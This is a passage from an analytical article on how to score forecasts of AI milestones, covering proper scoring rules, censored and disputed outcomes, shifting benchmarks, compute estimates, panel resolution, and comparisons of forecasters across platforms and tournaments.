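Zobolas and colleagues also used simulations to test how much the problem matters in practice. The Brier score for a single late date was clearly biased and did poorly at separating good models from bad ones, while the censored log score behaved as a proper scoring rule should. Zobolas and colleagues recommend at least 50 to 100 test cases. The 2016 survey of machine learning researchers covered only 32 narrow tasks, so even a valid score might not have distinguished similar forecasters.

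### Forecasts that include "never"

A forecaster may believe that AI will never reach some milestone. Survival analysts face the same situation when a treatment cures some patients. The log score handles this easily because the probability of "not yet" includes the probability of "never".

If a forecast gives a probability of 0.20 to "never" and the milestone then arrives, every later year adds at least 0.20² = 0.04 to the CRPS. The score is therefore infinite unless the evaluator stops counting at some horizon.

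The choice of horizon can change which forecast scores better. Suppose the milestone arrives at the start of 2030. Forecaster P gave that date a probability of 0.80 and "never" a probability of 0.20, while forecaster Q was certain of the start of 2032. With a horizon at the start of 2050, P scores 0.8 years and Q scores 2 years (lower is better). With a horizon at the start of 2100, P scores 2.8 years and Q scores 2. Q scores better once the horizon is more than 50 years after the event.

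The effect would be noticeable for real forecasts. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 20% chance that the panel would not agree on artificial general intelligence before 2100. If the panel agreed in 2050, that 20% alone would add two years to the CRPS with a horizon of 2100. If the whole 20% was assigned to "never", extending the horizon to 2200 would add another four years.

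An evaluator can also gradually reduce the weight on later dates. If the weight starts at 1 when the question opens and halves every ten years, a 20% chance of "never" adds a total of 0.41 to the score for a milestone that arrives after five years. The score is finite and still proper, but the evaluator now has to make an arbitrary choice of rate instead of horizon. Whichever is used, it should reflect how far ahead the forecast's users need to plan.

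Neither a cut-off nor a longer wait can test a forecast of "never". Someone who expects the milestone in year 5 and someone who thinks it impossible may have the same score at the end of year 4. More generally, Jonkers and colleagues point out that two years of observations can support a five-year forecast only by extrapolation. Likewise, a good record on milestones due by 2026 is evidence about a forecast for 2050 only by extrapolation.

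### Forecasts that change over time

Forecasters on platforms can revise their predictions while a question is open, and the passage of time should change a forecast even without other news. If the milestone has not happened by the end of year 2, A should remove the 0.35 assigned to the first two years and divide the remaining probabilities by 0.65. That gives 0.385 for year 3, 0.462 for year 4 and 0.154 for later.

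An evaluator can calculate the log score in stages as time passes, without waiting for the milestone. A scores ln 0.65 = −0.431 for the two years without a milestone. If the milestone then comes in year 3, the revised forecast scores ln 0.385 = −0.956. The total is −1.386, the same as the original forecast's score for year 3.

Platforms more often average the score over the time a question is open, so that early forecasts count. In an example from Metaculus, a question is open for five days. A forecaster makes no prediction on the first day, which counts as 0, and then has daily scores of −32, 49, 49 and 68, for an average of 27. The forecaster doesn't update the prediction on the fourth day, so the third day's prediction continues to count.

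Scoring is harder when a question can resolve early. Metaculus uses the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve as yes at any time but as no only in 2030. If Metaculus averaged scores only up to the resolution, the first month's score would be the whole average if someone landed after one month, but only a small part of it if nobody landed. Forecasters would do best by starting near 100% and lowering their predictions later.

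Metaculus therefore counts a score of zero for all the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date. Each day then has the same weight whatever happens, as if it were a separate question. The drawback is that a correct forecast can score very low. A prediction of 80% gets 68 points on Metaculus' Baseline scale if the answer is yes. But a forecaster who holds that prediction from the opening of a five-year question gets only 6.8 points if the question resolves as yes after six months.

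Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found that Good Judgment Open did not make this adjustment. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening at the end of the second week. Otherwise it never happens, and the question closes after 52 weeks. If it happens, the first two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up 2/52 of it. A forecaster who predicts *p* for those two weeks and zero afterwards has an expected penalty of

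0.1(1 − *p*)² + 0.9 × (2/52) × *p*².

A forecaster who believes the probability is 10% does best by predicting 74%, which lowers the expected penalty from 0.081 to 0.026. Giving the first two weeks a weight of 2/52 in both cases makes 10% the best prediction again. Without this adjustment, the best prediction under the log score is also 74%.

The incentive can be even stronger for rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening on the first day of a two-year question and can't happen later. The best prediction for that day is about 88%. (Sempere and Lawsen give 99.86%, but they put 1 into their formula where the probability of 0.01 belongs.)

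Sempere and Lawsen thought forecasters might respond to such incentives without noticing. On a Good Judgment Open question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 2021, the consensus started much higher than seemed reasonable and then fell, as the scoring rule would encourage. This is weak evidence, because it is only one question and people often overestimate the chance of dramatic events anyway.

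The flaw could also have affected research on how to combine forecasts. In another of Sempere and Lawsen's examples, pushing honest probabilities towards 0% or 100% lowered the expected penalty from 0.193 to 0.182 under the flawed rule, but raised it from 0.154 to 0.160 under the corrected one. This adjustment, called extremizing, was part of the method with which the Good Judgment Project won a US intelligence tournament. Sempere and Lawsen guessed that the flaw had a small effect on the project's results.

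Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the problem. It had raised the issue during the intelligence tournament, but the other participants voted against a correction. Its separate platform for professional forecasters already used a proper rule in 2021. (The terminology is confusing: Metaculus calls its added zeros "score truncation", while Sempere and Lawsen's advice to Good Judgment Open is not to "truncate" the participation rate. Both mean that the full scheduled period should count.)

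Scoring unresolved questions as zero doesn't make an interim leaderboard fair. Suppose a tournament has 100 questions on whether a milestone will arrive by 2030, each with a true probability of 30%. By 2027 perhaps 12 have resolved, all as yes. On those 12, someone who said 90% every time leads with a log score of −0.105 per question, compared with −1.204 for someone who correctly said 30%. When all 100 questions have closed, their averages will be about −1.643 and −0.611, which puts the 30% forecaster ahead. Until then, a leaderboard should either leave out the questions that resolved early or score the outstanding ones on their shorter-term forecasts.

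Forecasters may care more about the interim ranking than the final one. Sempere and Lawsen quote a highly ranked forecaster on the platform CSET-Foretell who was predicting whether the US government would sue Apple, Amazon or Facebook within four years. The forecaster expected to earn many points if the answer was yes, and probably wouldn't care about the score by the time the question could resolve as no. A proper scoring rule gives such a forecaster little reason to be honest about a milestone that may be decades away.

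## Outcomes that are disputed or measured with error

The earlier examples treated the outcome as known. For many AI milestones, however, the date depends on how someone reads the criteria, which version of a test counts, or who took the measurement, so the resolution (the official decision on what the outcome was) could often have been different.

Suppose the organisers in the running example can't decide whether the milestone was reached in year 2 or year 3, because a laboratory demonstrated its system in December and published the details in January. On the log score, B leads if they choose year 3, as before, but A leads if they choose year 2, with −1.204 against B's −2.996. On the RPS, A leads in either case, and for year 2 A scores 0.595 against B's 0.725.

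The RPS does not always protect the ranking.

| Disputed years | Log score leader (earlier year, later year) | RPS leader (earlier year, later year) |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 or year 2 | B, A | B, A |
| Year 2 or year 3 | A, B | A, A |
| Year 3 or year 4 | B, A | A, A |
| Year 4 or later | A, B | A, B |

Moving the outcome one bin earlier changes only one term of the RPS, the squared error at the boundary between the two bins. That term goes from *F*² to (1 − *F*)², where *F* is the cumulative probability at the boundary, so A's lead over B changes by twice the difference between their cumulative probabilities there. Both gave 0.35 at the end of year 2, so a dispute over which side of that boundary the outcome falls on leaves A's lead at 0.13. At the end of year 1, A gave 0.05 and B gave 0.30, so moving the outcome earlier across that boundary turns A's lead of 0.13 into a deficit of 0.37.

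On a continuous scale, moving the outcome by a day changes a forecaster's CRPS by at most a day, but the change in the log score has no fixed limit. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced their Olympiad gold medals about two days apart, so using one date rather than the other as the outcome could change a CRPS by about two days at most.

### Criteria that people read differently

Metaculus has two much-cited date questions about general AI. The easier one is *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), and the harder one is *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus). Each requires a single system that can pass four tests.

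| "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test as demanding as the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, a former chatbot award | Reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that includes images and audio |
| Score 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas (puzzles about what a pronoun refers to) | Score at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on a broad set of exam questions |
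| Reach the 75th percentile of students on the SAT's mathematics section, from images of the pages | Solve 90% of interview-level problems in the APPS programming benchmark with a single answer to each |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions |

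People have disagreed about how to apply these criteria, although they look precise. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argued that the Turing test was the hardest of the four "weakly general" tests because it was the only adversarial one. By February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, counted it as passed and thought only the Atari game remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). But Mollick credited the three passes to three different models, GPT-4.5, GPT-3 and GPT-4, and the question requires a single system to pass all four tests.

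People can also disagree about what "one system" means. A critic pointed out in *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* that someone could fine-tune a single language model on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and Montezuma's Revenge. One set of weights would then handle all the tasks, but few people would call the result general.

Manifold's *When will the first general AI system*, a prediction-market version of the question, resolves by a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of a committee made up of the question's author and two AI experts, whichever comes first. The resolution date, however, is the day someone first described the system publicly. A committee could therefore rule in 2028 that the milestone was reached in 2026. The evaluator would then have to decide whether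 to count forecasts submitted in 2027, after the event had happened.

In October 2025 Metaculus' "weakly general" question was open, with an estimate of 17 October 2027. Its "general" question was still open in early December 2026, with an estimate of 15 April 2030, down from April 2033 in February. But in September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted. A forecast of AGI in April 2030 would be more than three years too late by Huang's account but could still be exactly right by Metaculus' criteria.

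Small changes of wording can matter as much as technical criteria. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* originally had "by 2025" in its title, which some readers take to exclude 2025. The market's author changed the phrase to "by the end of 2025" in July 2024, a year before AI systems reached gold. The description already listed 2025 as a qualifying year, but anyone who had read only the title could have forecast for an earlier deadline. The market would resolve yes if either of two named people acknowledged the result.

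### Benchmarks that change before the deadline

A numerical outcome can be just as uncertain, as several questions in AI Digest's survey for 2025 show.

Epoch AI first put the year's best score on OSWorld, the computer-use benchmark, at 66.3% and later revised it to 72.6%. The revision reverses the ranking of two forecasters who predicted 63% and 72%. It would also change the answer to whether AI had matched people, because Binksmith and colleagues gave the human success rate as 72.4%. Even the revised score is hard to compare with the human one, because OSWorld's maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025 and about a tenth of the task instructions after that, and another tenth of the tasks rely on live data from the web.

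Survey respondents forecast the best score on the original seven tasks of RE-Bench, a machine learning benchmark. The resolution of 1.13 came from an evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro on only five of those tasks. If the model had averaged 0.8 on the other two, its score on all seven would have been 1.04, and if it had averaged 1.5, the score would have been 1.24. So the median forecast of 1.1 could have been too high or too low. Nobody had tested two other strong models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which might have scored higher.

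Missing tasks don't always matter this much. Planned Obsolescence reports that the winning model on Cybench, the cybersecurity benchmark, answered 32 of 39 tasks correctly. Anthropic had reimplemented only 39 of the benchmark's 40 tasks. With the missing task included, the model's score would have been between 80% and 82.5%.

On FrontierMath, respondents saw a starting score of about 24% for o3, which came from OpenAI. The final score of 40.7% came from Epoch AI, whose own best result for o3 was 18.7%. Someone who correctly expected a gain of 22 percentage points on a consistent test, and added it to OpenAI's number, would have forecast 46% and looked too optimistic because of the starting score.

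The starting figure for revenue was also misleading. The survey gave respondents a combined total of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that the total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. A respondent who expected revenue to quadruple would have forecast $18.8 billion from the first figure and $25.6 billion from the second, against an outcome of $30.4 billion. After xAI acquired the social network X, AI Digest also changed the definition to count only an estimate of the AI-related part of xAI's revenue.

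Test conditions can make an even larger difference. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the organisation's standard test software, which lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The same model scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests. A question about when AI will reach 90% on ARC-AGI-3 therefore needs to specify the software to have a definite answer.

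Changes in how outcomes are measured also affect forecasts for the end of 2026. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon reported by METR would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and noted that METR would need new tasks to measure one that long. Early in the year METR added longer tasks to its set and removed flawed ones, and its estimates of the pace of progress rose, as *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year* describes. In November METR reported, in a post on the growing difficulty of measuring AI research skills, that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

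That is close to Cotra's median, but METR measured it on different tasks from those it was using when she made the forecast. Her forecast was for whatever METR reported, so an evaluator can still score it against this figure. A forecast about the old tasks needs a different resolution. Those tasks may show only that the horizon exceeds some length, which an evaluator can score as a censored outcome.

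Cotra also forecast 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a change to the index's statistical method on 4 November 2026. A week later, Epoch AI reported a record of 174, up from a previous high of 169. Anyone scoring index forecasts at the end of the year should check how much the new method alone changes the index values.

### Training compute is mostly an estimate

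Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two ways to estimate it. One multiplies the hardware's capacity by how long and how intensively it was used, and the other counts operations from the model's architecture and training data. Epoch AI prefers the second when it has enough information, because estimates based on hardware usually require more assumptions.

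Public estimates of a model's training compute can be wrong by a lot. Mollick corrected an article after Anthropic told him that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-operation model (quoted in Willison, 2025). In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of its models' training compute had typically been too high. Most Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ operations.

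A factor-of-two error in the measured outcome can reverse a ranking. In the earlier compute example, the two forecasts centre on 10²⁶ and 10²⁷ operations, each with a standard deviation of 0.3 powers of ten. If an outside estimate puts the run at 4×10²⁶ operations but the true figure is 2×10²⁶, the forecaster who centred on 10²⁶ scores worse despite being closer to the truth.

| | Low forecaster | High forecaster |
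|---|---|---|
| Log score against the estimate (higher is better) | −1.729 | **−0.595** |
| Log score against the true figure | **−0.218** | −2.429 |
| CRPS against the estimate, in powers of ten (lower is better) | 0.438 | **0.254** |
| CRPS against the true figure | **0.181** | 0.532 |

People also disagree about what counts as training compute. Developers now train models to reason after the main training run, and Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues that adding the compute from both stages can understate a model's capabilities. Compute for reasoning training had been growing about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. A model that uses 8×10²⁵ operations for the main run and 3×10²⁵ for reasoning training passes 10²⁶ only if both count.

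### Voiding the question

Organisers can void a question that they can't resolve fairly, which removes it from everyone's score. AI Digest's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its persuasion rating from medium to high. AI Digest voided the question after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025.

Deciding whether to void a question requires judgment. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave unresolved a second question, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, because OpenAI had redefined that category. It was eventually resolved "yes". The median respondent had given this outcome a 30% probability, and had given 60% and 65% to increases in OpenAI's cybersecurity and model autonomy ratings, both of which also happened. The average squared error of these medians is 0.26 for the three questions, but would have been 0.14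 if the organisers had voided the CBRN question.

Voiding questions does systematic harm only if it is related to the outcome. It often is, because a borderline success is harder to judge than a clear failure. Suppose organisers ask 100 questions about milestones that each have a 30% chance of arriving by a deadline. They void half of the questions where the milestone arrives, because the evidence is disputed, and resolve every question where it doesn't as no. On average, they keep 15 questions that resolve as yes and 70 that resolve as no. Forecasters then score best by reporting 15/85, or about 18%, and those who report the true 30% look too optimistic.

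This is the same selection bias as when an evaluator scores only the milestones that AI has reached. Organisers can reduce it by stating in advance what would void a question and by naming a fallback measure. For the weapons-risk question, for example, they could have specified that the old definition would still apply if OpenAI changed its framework.

### Scoring against more than one outcome

If the evidence supports both year 2 and year 3, an evaluator can score each forecast against both and average the scores, weighted by how likely each year is to be correct. A leads B by 1.792 on the log score if the answer is year 2 and trails by 0.182 if it is year 3. B therefore has the better average log score only if the evaluator is more than 91% sure of year 3. On the RPS, A leads by 0.13 whatever the weights.

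If the weights are correct, the average has the same expected value as a score against the true outcome, so a proper rule stays proper. The weights have to come from evidence about the event, such as laboratory records. If the evaluator takes them from the forecasts being scored, a forecaster can influence the outcome used to calculate their own score, as in the survival scores that fill in missing outcomes from the forecast.

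The RPS and the CRPS can also compare the forecast's cumulative distribution directly with one that represents the evaluator's uncertainty. If the evaluator assigns a 40% chance to year 2 and a 60% chance to year 3, the forecast's cumulative probability at the end of year 2 is compared with 0.40 instead of 0 or 1. A then scores 0.175 and B scores 0.305. Averaging the ordinary scores for the two years, weighted by those chances, gives 0.415 and 0.545. Both are higher by 0.24, and this difference doesn't depend on the forecast, so the two methods always rank forecasts the same way.

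A simpler approach is to record the outcome as "year 2 or year 3" and take the log of the combined probability. This puts A ahead, as merging those two bins did earlier. The method is sound only if the organisers are equally likely to give the vague resolution whichever of the two years is correct. Suppose they could always identify an arrival in year 2 but recorded every arrival in year 3 as "year 2 or year 3". Forecasters would then do best by moving all their year 3 probability to year 2, where it would count under either resolution.

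Evaluators who don't want to choose weights can report the ranking under each defensible resolution, so readers can see whether the dispute affects it. In the running example, A leads on the RPS under either date, but the log score leader depends on the ruling. Evaluators should list the defensible resolutions before anyone computes the scores, since someone who knows the results could leave out an inconvenient resolution. This method suits research better than tournaments with prizes, which need a single result.

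### Correcting for errors of known size

When an outcome is measured with noise, an ordinary proper scoring rule rewards good forecasts of the measurement, which may be worse forecasts of the truth. Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about a model's true compute has a standard deviation of 0.3 powers of ten, and the outside estimates used for scoring have independent errors with the same standard deviation. The forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting a standard deviation of 0.42, which combines the forecaster's uncertainty with the measurement error.

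Forecasters can choose to predict the published estimate itself. To assess forecasts of the true value instead, Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, adjusts the scoring rule so that the score, averaged over possible measurement errors, equals the score the forecast would have received against the true value.

For a normal forecast with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the log score contains the term −(*y* − *μ*)²/2*σ*². Measurement error with standard deviation *ω* makes the squared distance too large by *ω*² on average, so the corrected rule uses (*y* − *μ*)² − *ω*² instead.

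The correction matters most when one forecaster is sharper than another. Suppose two forecasts have the same centre, with standard deviations of 0.15 and 0.3 powers of ten. The published estimate is 0.35 from the centre, and such estimates are typically off by 0.3. The ordinary log scores are −1.744 for the sharp forecast and −0.396 for the wide one. The corrected scores are 0.256 and 0.104, which puts the sharp forecast ahead. The ordinary score penalises the forecaster for the full 0.35, even though measurement error alone could easily produce a gap of that size.

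Ferro also gives a general method for categorical outcomes, which can be applied to the RPS. Suppose outsiders wrongly classify a fifth of the models below 10²⁶ operations as above it, and never make the opposite mistake. If a forecaster gives a model a 30% chance of being above the threshold, the ordinary squared error is 0.49 if the model is above it and 0.09 if it is below. The corrected penalty is still 0.49 when outsiders record the model as above, but −0.01 when they record it as below. For a model that is really below the threshold, the corrected penalty averages 0.2 × 0.49 − 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.09, which equals the ordinary squared error for the true outcome.

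The corrected score can be negative, which makes no sense as a penalty for a single forecast, so it is useful only as an average over many questions. The method also requires the evaluator to know how large the errors tend to be. This makes it poorly suited to AI compute estimates at present. Kaplan's account suggests that the errors for Anthropic's models were biased in one direction. Correcting that bias requires knowing its average size, and developers disclose too few true figures for outsiders to calculate it.

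### Letting a panel decide

Some outcomes are too vague or distant for any of these remedies. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose rewarding forecasters for predicting the median forecast of another group of skilled forecasters. The evaluator can compute this score without waiting for the event. The idea is that forecasters who can't coordinate will expect the other group to reason well, so their best guess about its answer is their best guess about the truth.

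The incentive to report one's true forecast weakens when a forecaster knows or believes something that others don't. Someone who gives a milestone a 60% chance, but expects the other group to say 20%, does best by reporting 20%. Two groups that make the same mistake will also both score well. Reciprocal scores therefore measure how well people predict informed opinion, and they are evidence of accuracy only to the extent that informed opinion is right.

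A panel can also be hypothetical. In a pilot survey of eight experts and ten superforecasters, METR asked about a threefold acceleration in "effective compute", a measure that combines more computing with better algorithms. Measuring it requires judging when two very different models perform equally well, which METR defined by the assessment of a theoretical panel of experts. Some participants still seemed to interpret the concepts differently. The median expert gave the acceleration a 20% chance by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. An evaluator would have to assemble the panel before scoring these forecasts.

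The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel plans to have its own members judge the outcome. In the panel's first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, and asked what percentage of panellists would then choose each description as the best match. Murphy and colleagues originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. After criticism, they changed this to say that the average expert expected 23% of panellists to choose it. *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's announcement of the survey, received the same correction.

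The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the difference matters. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel has a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid and a 20% chance if it isn't. The table also uses 90% and 20% as the shares of panellists who would choose "rapid" in those two cases.

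| Question | Best answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is rapid progress? | 23% |
| How likely is the panel to choose "rapid"? | 36% |
| What share of panellists will choose "rapid", scored by squared error? | 36% |
| What share of panellists will choose "rapid", scored by absolute error? | 20% |

The institute scores this question by squared error, so respondents do best on average by reporting the share they expect. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23% would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance. An expert who gave the same answer but trusted the panel to be unanimous and correct would give it a 23% chance. The published average doesn't distinguish between these beliefs. Some respondents probably also answered the wrong question. The text ran to three and a half pages, and one superforecaster said he had made this mistake.

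The institute replied that it needed a question it could score, because people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, added that asking about the panel separates a stubborn individual's views from those of other experts. The problem concerned one of 18 questions, and titotal accepted Karger's argument that it had little effect on the report's main findings.

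titotal suggests asking experts directly for the probability of each scenario, and then how likely the panel is to choose it and what share would agree with them if it came true. The direct answer would show what experts believe about AI. The institute could score the panel forecast in 2030, but it could score the conditional one only for experts who thought that their scenario had come true.

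## Comparing forecasters across questions

To rank forecasters, an evaluator has to combine scores from questions that differ in units, difficulty and who answered them. A forecaster can rank higher because they answered easier questions, or because one question measured in large units dominates the total. Evaluators correct for this by standardising the scores, or by comparing each forecaster with a baseline or with other forecasters, and each correction can change the ranking.

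### Standardising scores within a question

Three forecasters answer one question about a date and one about a benchmark score, and an evaluator computes the CRPS (lower is better) for each answer.

| Forecaster | Date question (years) | Benchmark question (percentage points) | Plain sum | Average standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 12 | 12.5 | 0 |
| Second | 1.0 | 6 | 7.0 | −0.61 |
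| Third | 1.5 | 9 | 10.5 | +0.61 |

The plain sum adds years to percentage points, so the benchmark question almost entirely determines the ranking, and the first forecaster comes last. To standardise the scores, the evaluator subtracts the average score on each question and divides by the standard deviation for that question. The two questions then count equally, and the third forecaster comes last.

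Dividing scores by their standard deviation across forecasters can make a proper rule improper, because that standard deviation depends on the outcome. If four people give an event probabilities of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%, their squared errors have a standard deviation of 0.034 if it doesn't happen and 0.158 if it does. Standardising therefore gives squared errors less than a quarter as much weight if the event happens as if it doesn't. A fifth forecaster who believes the probability is 20% would get the best expected score by reporting about 5%. An evaluator can avoid this by fixing the divisor in advance, for example from the spread of scores in an earlier round.

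Standardising also assumes that everyone answered the same questions. If one forecaster averages a Brier score of 0.05 on questions where most people score 0.08, and another averages 0.15 where most people score 0.22, the second has the worse raw score but beats most people by more. ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting systems, therefore adjusts its scores for question difficulty. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that the superforecasters ForecastBench used as its human standard had no questions in common with the newest AI models. Any comparison between the two groups depends entirely on the adjustment.

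### Metaculus' Baseline and Peer scores

If a question has *N* options and the forecaster gave the correct one a probability *p*, Metaculus' Baseline score is

100 × (1 + ln *p* / ln *N*).

Equal probabilities score 0, and certainty about the correct option would score 100. For a date or quantity, the score is 50 times the logarithm of the forecast's density relative to that of a flat forecast over the range.

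The Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100. For dates and quantities, the multiplier appears to be 50, since Metaculus lists a maximum Peer score of 408 for these questions and 691 for yes-or-no questions.

The next table treats the five bins of the running example as five options and adds a third forecaster who gives each bin 0.20.

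| | Baseline, year 3 | Peer, year 3 | Baseline, year 2 | Peer, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13.9 | 2.0 | 25.2 | 109.9 |
| B | 25.2 | 29.4 | −86.1 | −158.9 |
| Equal probabilities | 0 | −31.4 | 0 | 49.0 |

The Peer scores on each question add up to zero, so each forecaster's score depends on who else took part. If a fourth person had given year 3 a probability of 1%, A's Peer score for that outcome would have risen from 2 to 109 without any change in A's forecast. A Peer score from a tournament of bots therefore isn't comparable with one from the main site, where the Community Prediction has an average Peer score of 14.8.

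Baseline and Peer scores can also rank the same people differently, because they weight question types differently. A difference of 1 in the log score is worth 144 Baseline points on a yes-or-no question and 50 on a date question. In a Peer comparison between two people, the same difference is worth 100 points on a yes-or-no question and 50 on a date question. Someone who beats a rival by 0.3 in log score on a yes-or-no question and loses by 0.7 on a date question is therefore 8 points ahead on Baseline scores but 5 points behind in the Peer comparison.

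Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores and counts unanswered questions as zero, which rewards answering more questions. In spring 2026, a bot called Preseen-Chestnut had an average Peer score of 23.2 on 71 questions. Its average was the fifth best among the top 20 on a combined leaderboard of people and bots, but it ranked 15th because most of the others had answered more than 90 questions.

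Each forecaster with a positive total score receives prize money in proportion to the square of that total, which rewards risk. A forecaster with an even chance of scoring 0 or 200 earns twice as much, on average, as one certain to score 100. Metaculus considers the method essentially proper when a tournament has enough independent questions, since a forecaster's gambles then tend to cancel out.

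### What counts as a fair baseline

A flat forecast is easy to beat on many questions, so evaluators often prefer a baseline that uses past data. *Mind the Baseline*, a 2025 study of COVID-19 and influenza forecasts, tested ten kinds of baseline model. The share of influenza models that beat the baseline ranged from 10% to 93%, depending on the baseline. No baseline met all the study's criteria, and the well-calibrated ones didn't necessarily forecast well.

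The choice of baseline also changed the order of the models, even though every model was compared with the same baseline. This can happen when an evaluator divides each score by the baseline's score before averaging. For example, one model might have a CRPS of 1 on the first question and 4 on the second, while another has 2 on both. If the baseline scores 1 and 8, the first model's average ratio is 0.75 and the second's is 1.125, so the first ranks higher because its ratio is lower. If the baseline scores 4 on both questions, the average ratios are 0.625 and 0.50, and the second model ranks higher. Dividing total scores by the baseline's total, or subtracting the baseline's score, would leave the order unchanged if every model answered every question.

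For AI milestones, two natural baselines are "no change" and a continuation of the recent trend. "No change" is hard to beat on questions about rare events, even for a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. If 20 unrelated events each have a 5% chance of happening, there is a 36% chance that none happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0% every time outscores one who correctly said 5%.

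### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest published test of this kind that covers AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute held between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, published in September 2025, reports the results for the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

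Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between the 50th and 57th percentiles, and the differences weren't statistically significant. By comparison, a sample of the educated public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

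Individual participants did not beat either "no change" or a simple trend extrapolation. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians beat "no change", but none that they beat the extrapolation.

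The groups performed equally well overall but very differently on AI questions. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on three language-model benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
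| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold medal in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| **Average probability** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** | |

If the four questions were independent, the ratios would multiply to a joint likelihood ratio of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. Someone who started with even odds between the two groups' views of AI would then be 98% sure that the experts' view was better.

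The questions were not independent, because general improvements in language models could raise all four results together. In the extreme case, all four outcomes would depend on a single event, such as rapid progress. If experts had given that event a 25% chance and superforecasters had given it 10%, each question would have shown a ratio of 2.5 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios would give 39 to 1, but the correct joint ratio would still be 2.5 to 1. Participants forecast each question separately, so the probabilities they would have given to all four outcomes occurring together are unknown.

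Treating the four outcomes as independent also implies that experts gave them a joint probability of about 1 in 500, and superforecasters about 1 in 32,000. Participants probably believed neither figure, because someone surprised by the first benchmark result would surely have raised their forecasts for the others.

Like any comparison of log scores, the ratio also gives no credit for near misses. Superforecasters were generally more pessimistic about AI progress, so the RPS might well have favoured the experts too, but the four pairs of probabilities aren't enough to show by how much.

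Both groups expected too much progress in climate technology, but the superforecasters' medians were closer to the outcomes. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. The experts on these questions were climate specialists, so an average over all 38 questions is weak evidence about whom to trust on AI.

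Accuracy on the resolved questions also had almost no correlation with participants' estimates of the risk of human extinction or other catastrophes by 2100. The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts gain 2.20 on the log score relative to the superforecasters. If he doesn't, they lose only 0.08, so that outcome would hardly distinguish the groups.

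### Earlier contests on AI progress

In 2019 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions for the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament, which had cash prizes. By June 2023, 69 had resolved unambiguously. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored Metaculus' combined forecast as it stood when each question closed.

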